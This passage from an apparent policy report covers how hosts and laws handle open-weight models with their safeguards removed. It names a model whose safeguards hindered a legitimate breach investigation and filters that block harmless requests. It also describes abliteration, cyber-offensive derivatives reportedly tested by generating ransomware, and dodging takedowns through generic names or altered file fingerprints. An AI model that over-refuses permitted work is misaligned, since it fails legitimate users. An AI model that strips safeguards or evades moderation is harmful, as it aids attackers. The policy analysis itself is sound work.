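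Lin and colleagues found many web applications that ignored licence limits on commercial use, so many businesses apparently don't expect those limits to be enforced.

Staged release, in which a developer offers a model as a service before publishing its weights, gives the developer more control. Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3, offering it as a service from 16 July 2026 and publishing the weights on 27 July. The British and American governments' assessment came out four days before the weights.

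A developer that keeps its weights can keep changing the safeguards after release. The technology news site The Stack reports that Anthropic brought back Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June, after the US government lifted its export controls, with stronger protection against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic admitted that the new filters would block some requests that were probably harmless. Moonshot could strengthen the safeguards on its own service in the same way, but not on copies of K3 on other people's machines. Staging a release therefore helps only if the developer is willing to delay or cancel the last stage.

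### Hugging Face's rules

In 2022, Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the model GPT-4chan. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) recounts that the chief executive stepped in after three days. He was willing to keep the model if its maker added warnings and made it harder for people without technical skills to use, but staff later blocked it. The company announced an updated policy a year later in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023).

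Before uploading anything to Hugging Face, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, which records the policy as it stood in August 2026. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend or close accounts, and users can dispute its decisions. The policy also prohibits content designed to damage computer systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*.

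Hugging Face added the uploaders' duty to its terms after pressure from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. eSafety had warned the company that Australians were downloading models from its site and using them to make child sexual exploitation material, some of it depicting real children and abuse survivors. Hugging Face must now enforce the new terms when it learns of a breach. If the company doesn't, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. A government can therefore influence a host even when it can't identify who uploaded a model.

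None of these rules plainly bans abliterated models. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that someone who strips out a model's safeguards did not necessarily design it for cyberattacks. In early October, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. The same uploader's other altered models remained available, including another version of GLM-5.3 that, according to its maker, refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Users must accept conditions before downloading that version.

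If Hugging Face objected to the advertising, it should have removed several other models too. Another derivative of GLM-5.3, described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", remained available. Its makers claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware and programs that record a victim's keystrokes. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

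This may be because the company mostly reacts to complaints. In an earlier case, *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member called no-mad told the owner of an image-generating app that the company had flagged the app after a private report. The owner could still edit it and get it reinstated by adding safeguards or removing the offending pictures. This approach is reasonable for an app running on the company's own site, but it works less well for downloadable weights because users can leave out the added safeguards.

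Complaints about models of real people have had a similarly uneven effect. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that most of the uploaders Transformer had identified a year earlier still seemed to have accounts, although Hugging Face had removed some or all of their models. Hugging Face had also removed the model that referred to an actress at 15, which was still available when Transformer first complained, but many similar models of other women remained.

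GitHub, which hosts code, has a broader written rule on sexual images. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* bans projects that encourage or suggest using AI to make sexual images of people without their consent, child sexual abuse material or violent extremist propaganda. GitHub's staff consider how a project's makers have configured and marketed it. GitHub is more permissive about security tools, because defenders use them too. Its *Active Malware or Exploits* describes restrictions on such tools as rare and temporary where possible. When GitHub restricts a tool, people usually have to log in to see the code, and GitHub does not try to purge every copy.

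Uploaders can write vaguer descriptions to get around rules that depend on how a model is marketed. For example, the people who moved banned models from Civitai to Hugging Face gave them generic names.

### Why models are hard to moderate

Gorwa and Veale trace the difficulty to two properties of models. First, a model contains content, since it can reproduce or closely reconstruct material from its training data, which can expose a host to claims over copyright or illegal images. Second, a model is a tool, and people can use the same one to research hate speech or to run a harassment campaign.

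Gorwa and Veale conclude that model hosts cannot simply borrow the approach of social networks, which mainly weigh free expression against public safety. A moderator can decide whether a photograph breaks a rule by looking at it, but a model's output depends on what the user types, so a moderator who tests some prompts may miss what others would produce. A model can also do more harm than a single post, because someone can connect it to a program that spreads its output automatically.

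A study of Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai found that all three platforms made up rules as problems arose, using licences, limits on access, automated checks and public consultation. At the time of the study, neither the laws on online platforms nor the laws on AI fully covered model hosts, which largely regulated themselves.

AI Forensics' tests of image-editing tools on Hugging Face have since drawn regulatory scrutiny in the EU and the UK, according to OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). Brandstätter (2026) reports for the news service MLex that the European Commission said in July it was examining the findings, and pointed to both the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms) and the AI Act. An examination is not a formal investigation, and the tests concerned tools that run on Hugging Face's own site, which are easier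 to regulate than files on a user's own computer.

### What a takedown achieves

Hosts and regulators can act against the people who alter models, the people who repackage them, or the companies that sell access.

| Target | What a successful action removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A producer | That person's original altered models | Copies in other accounts, which number about 1,800 for one producer's 192 models |
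| A redistributor | Compressed copies of many producers' models | The originals, which others can compress again |
| A paid host | Access for everyone who depends on that service | Public copies of the weights, and rival hosts |

Producers are the least promising target. There are more than a thousand of them, most published only one model, and automatic tools make them easy to replace.

Redistribution is more concentrated, so removing the three busiest accounts would eliminate about half of the compressed copies. The second-busiest account, which had made 936 copies, has disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models since 10a Labs collected its data. It is not clear whether Hugging Face or the account's owner removed them, or how many of the copies other people have replaced.

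Deleting a redistributor's page also leaves copies elsewhere. Only 14% of the applications 10a Labs found on GitHub mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face; far more mention Ollama's registry. Much of the Dolphin family's popularity with programmers comes from being available there by default, so removing it from Ollama's registry might affect more new applications than removing it from Hugging Face, though existing users would keep their copies. The same study found 110 applications that connect altered models to the messaging service Telegram, where people can use them without installing anything.

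Hosts could make re-uploading harder by blocking files with the same digital fingerprint as a banned model. Researchers traced the models from Civitai by matching fingerprints. But changing a single number in the file, or quantising the model, changes the fingerprint, so blocking would mainly catch careless re-uploads rather than deliberate ones.

Taking down a model can be worthwhile even if copies remain. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that distributing the results to everyone is a different matter. Takedowns are most useful soon after release, when fewer copies exist, and against people who won't search elsewhere. They are much less useful against an organised group that keeps an archive.

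Paid hosts have more to lose than hobbyists. The British company behind three of the world's most widely used nudify services blocked access from Australia after a formal warning, eSafety says. It acted because a regulator could identify it and threaten it with penalties. Australians had been visiting the services about 100,000 times a month, but that figure doesn't show how many abusive images the block prevented, since the company could keep operating elsewhere and its customers could try a rival.

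### Laws against sexual images and the tools that make them

The EU's AI Act bans selling, supplying or using certain AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The same ban applies to systems that generate child sexual abuse material, with an exception for people who have a legal defence under national law. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

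Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the conditions. A provider breaks the law if the system's intended purpose is to make this material. A provider can also break it without intending to, if two things are true:

- The material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design or abilities, and getting it does not require "significant technical modification".
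- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that result and to correct reported misuse.

People or organisations using a system break the law only if they use it for the purpose of making the banned material.

The ban clearly covers a company that sells fake nudes. Publishing a system as open source does not exempt it. It is less clear whether the ban covers a small adapter file, because the Act regulates AI systems and treats a model on its own as only a component of one. Someone who shares an adapter for making nude pictures of an actress might argue that it is not a system. The developer of the original image model might argue that adding the adapter was a significant technical modification. The answer may depend on the final version of the Commission's guidelines on the bans, which were open for comment in draft until 8 January 2027. The Act also generally exempts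 people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so prosecuting someone who makes images at home remains a matter for national criminal law.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A nudify business with a turnover of €200,000 would therefore face a fine of at most €14,000, which may not deter it much. An order to stop operating could have more effect, if regulators can enforce it.

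Early enforcement focused on distribution. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), on the first day of the ban the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were keeping nudify apps off their services. These companies distribute or advertise apps, but people usually get adapters from model hosts. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement of the ban, and victims can complain to them or go directly to court.

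Nine of the ten most popular nudify websites in the EU were still available on the day the ban took effect, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the regulators they needed, but one day is too soon to judge the law. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), expects the ban to make such material harder to produce and to push large companies to consider safeguards. Services based outside the EU will be harder to control.

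Britain has targeted models made for child abuse more directly. As introduced in February 2025, the Crime and Policing Bill made it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool designed to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence would cover the custom models that, according to IWF evidence, offenders share. Police who find an adapter trained on a known victim would not have to prove that its owner had used it. They would still have to identify anonymous owners, and the offence does not cover a general image model that someone else might misuse.

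The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including images made with AI. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law doesn't cover models, so a victim who knows that an image exists can use the law to get it taken down, but can't demand the removal of the adapter that produced it.

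### Laws about the models themselves

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it and adopt a copyright policy, among other duties. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies such a model generally becomes the provider of the new version only if

computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original

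If the original model took 10²⁴ calculations to train, a modifier would have to use more than about 3.3 × 10²³ to cross the threshold. Removing refusals takes so little computing that almost no hobbyist comes near that number.

A high threshold makes sense because without one, someone who adapts a model to Finnish might have to prepare the same kind of documents as a large company. But the amount of computing used for a modification is a poor measure of how much it has weakened a model's safeguards. The rule places few obligations on makers of altered models, although separate bans may still apply to them.

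The US executive order of 2 June 2026 concerns the period before release. It told federal agencies to adopt by 1 August a framework for reviewing models. It also called for a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities and decide which are powerful enough to be "covered frontier models". Such reviews will be much more informative about open-weight models if testers also remove the safeguards. However, developers can decline to take part, and many altered models derive from Chinese ones.

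Congress may go further. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both houses in November and that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, to require more reporting of safety incidents. They also report that a group of business leaders wants the government to have power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. For an open-weight model, the government would have to use that power before the weights are published.

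The most drastic option is to ban open-weight models. The Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models in July 2026, according to sources quoted in Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). An American ban would not remove existing copies or bind developers abroad. It would also deprive defenders of useful tools. In a case from the same month, a system of autonomous AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which investigated largely with AI, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its security team first tried a leading American model, but the model's safeguards hindered the investigation. The team then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026).

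That case is a good argument for letting defenders run models themselves. It is weaker support for publishing altered models, because none of these accounts describes the company's copy of GLM-5.2 as altered.

### Proposals and their problems

#### Resistance tests before release

Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to try to remove their own model's safeguards before publishing its weights, and to disclose the results. It says that if the safeguards can be removed and the model is highly capable, the developer should consider a controlled release or none at all. The organisation knew of no major open-weight release with a published test of this kind. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss came close. Its researchers trained away the model's refusals and published the results, but they did not try every way of removing the refusals.

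Probably no current model would meet a minimum standard for resisting safeguard removal. Hossain and colleagues broke the safeguards of all 21 models they tested, so a strict requirement could amount to a ban on capable open-weight models. A more useful test would measure what a model can do after its safeguards are removed, on the assumption that someone will remove them. A model that gives little dangerous help even then could be safe to publish with weak safeguards. Someone would still have to decide how much help is too much, which will be hard when each new model adds only slightly to what is already available.

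#### Identity checks

Services that sell access to altered models could verify who their customers are. Abliteration.ai, one such service, had no robust identity checks. These checks would let a service give access to a security company that shows it does authorised testing and refuse anonymous buyers.

Identity checks mainly burden legitimate users. Independent researchers may have no employer to vouch for them, and people with private medical or legal questions have good reason to ask them anonymously. A fraudster can use a stolen identity or download a smaller model instead. Checks on downloads from a host would be even weaker, because one approved person could publish the file elsewhere. Identity checks therefore make the most sense for powerful models that few people can run themselves, and for services that offer help with attacks.

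#### Duties on inference providers

Tech Against Terrorism proposes that inference providers, which run models on their own computers and sell the output, make reasonable checks on customers who use altered models on a large scale. The case for these checks is stronger for larger models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each, far too much for an ordinary home computer. Most people who want an altered version would therefore have to use somebody else's hardware.

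A provider that runs the model can see more of how it is used than a developer or a file host can. It could, for example, look for repeated attempts to write malware and suspend the account. But this requires inspecting conversations, some of them confidential, and many businesses choose open-weight models to avoid that. A company that only rents out computers may not know which model its customer has loaded. If providers had a duty to monitor use, they could move to countries with looser rules and take their customers with them. The duty would still put pressure on companies that depend on Western payment services or corporate clients.

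#### Punishing harmful acts and leaving the models lawful

The least restrictive proposal is to keep altered models legal and prosecute people who use them for fraud, hacking or abuse. This fits the view of Weidmann, who wrote the popular abliteration program and told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals just turns a model into "an answering machine". The proposal protects people who want fiction, security research or frank answers, and hosts would not have to guess why someone made a model.

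The strongest objection to relying on punishment is that it comes after the harm, and only if the police find the person responsible. An NPR report carried by WNYC described someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building in the United States. Researchers knew about it only because the person mentioned it in the chat room. For a crime that could kill many people, a later conviction is a poor substitute for prevention. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, argues that the benefits of removing safeguards do not outweigh the risks.

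The objection is stronger for some models than for others. An adapter trained on pictures of an abused child has no legitimate use for the person who downloads it, so the law can ban the adapter itself without burdening anyone else. An abliterated language model might be used to write a thriller, test a company's network or attack it, and a ban would stop the legitimate uses along with the attack.

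Arditi, whose research led to abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He wants researchers to look for a middle way between models that only the developer controls and models with nearly all their limits removed, 何 reports. Someone determined to remove the remaining limits from such a middle-way model probably still could, but fewer people would have a reason to.
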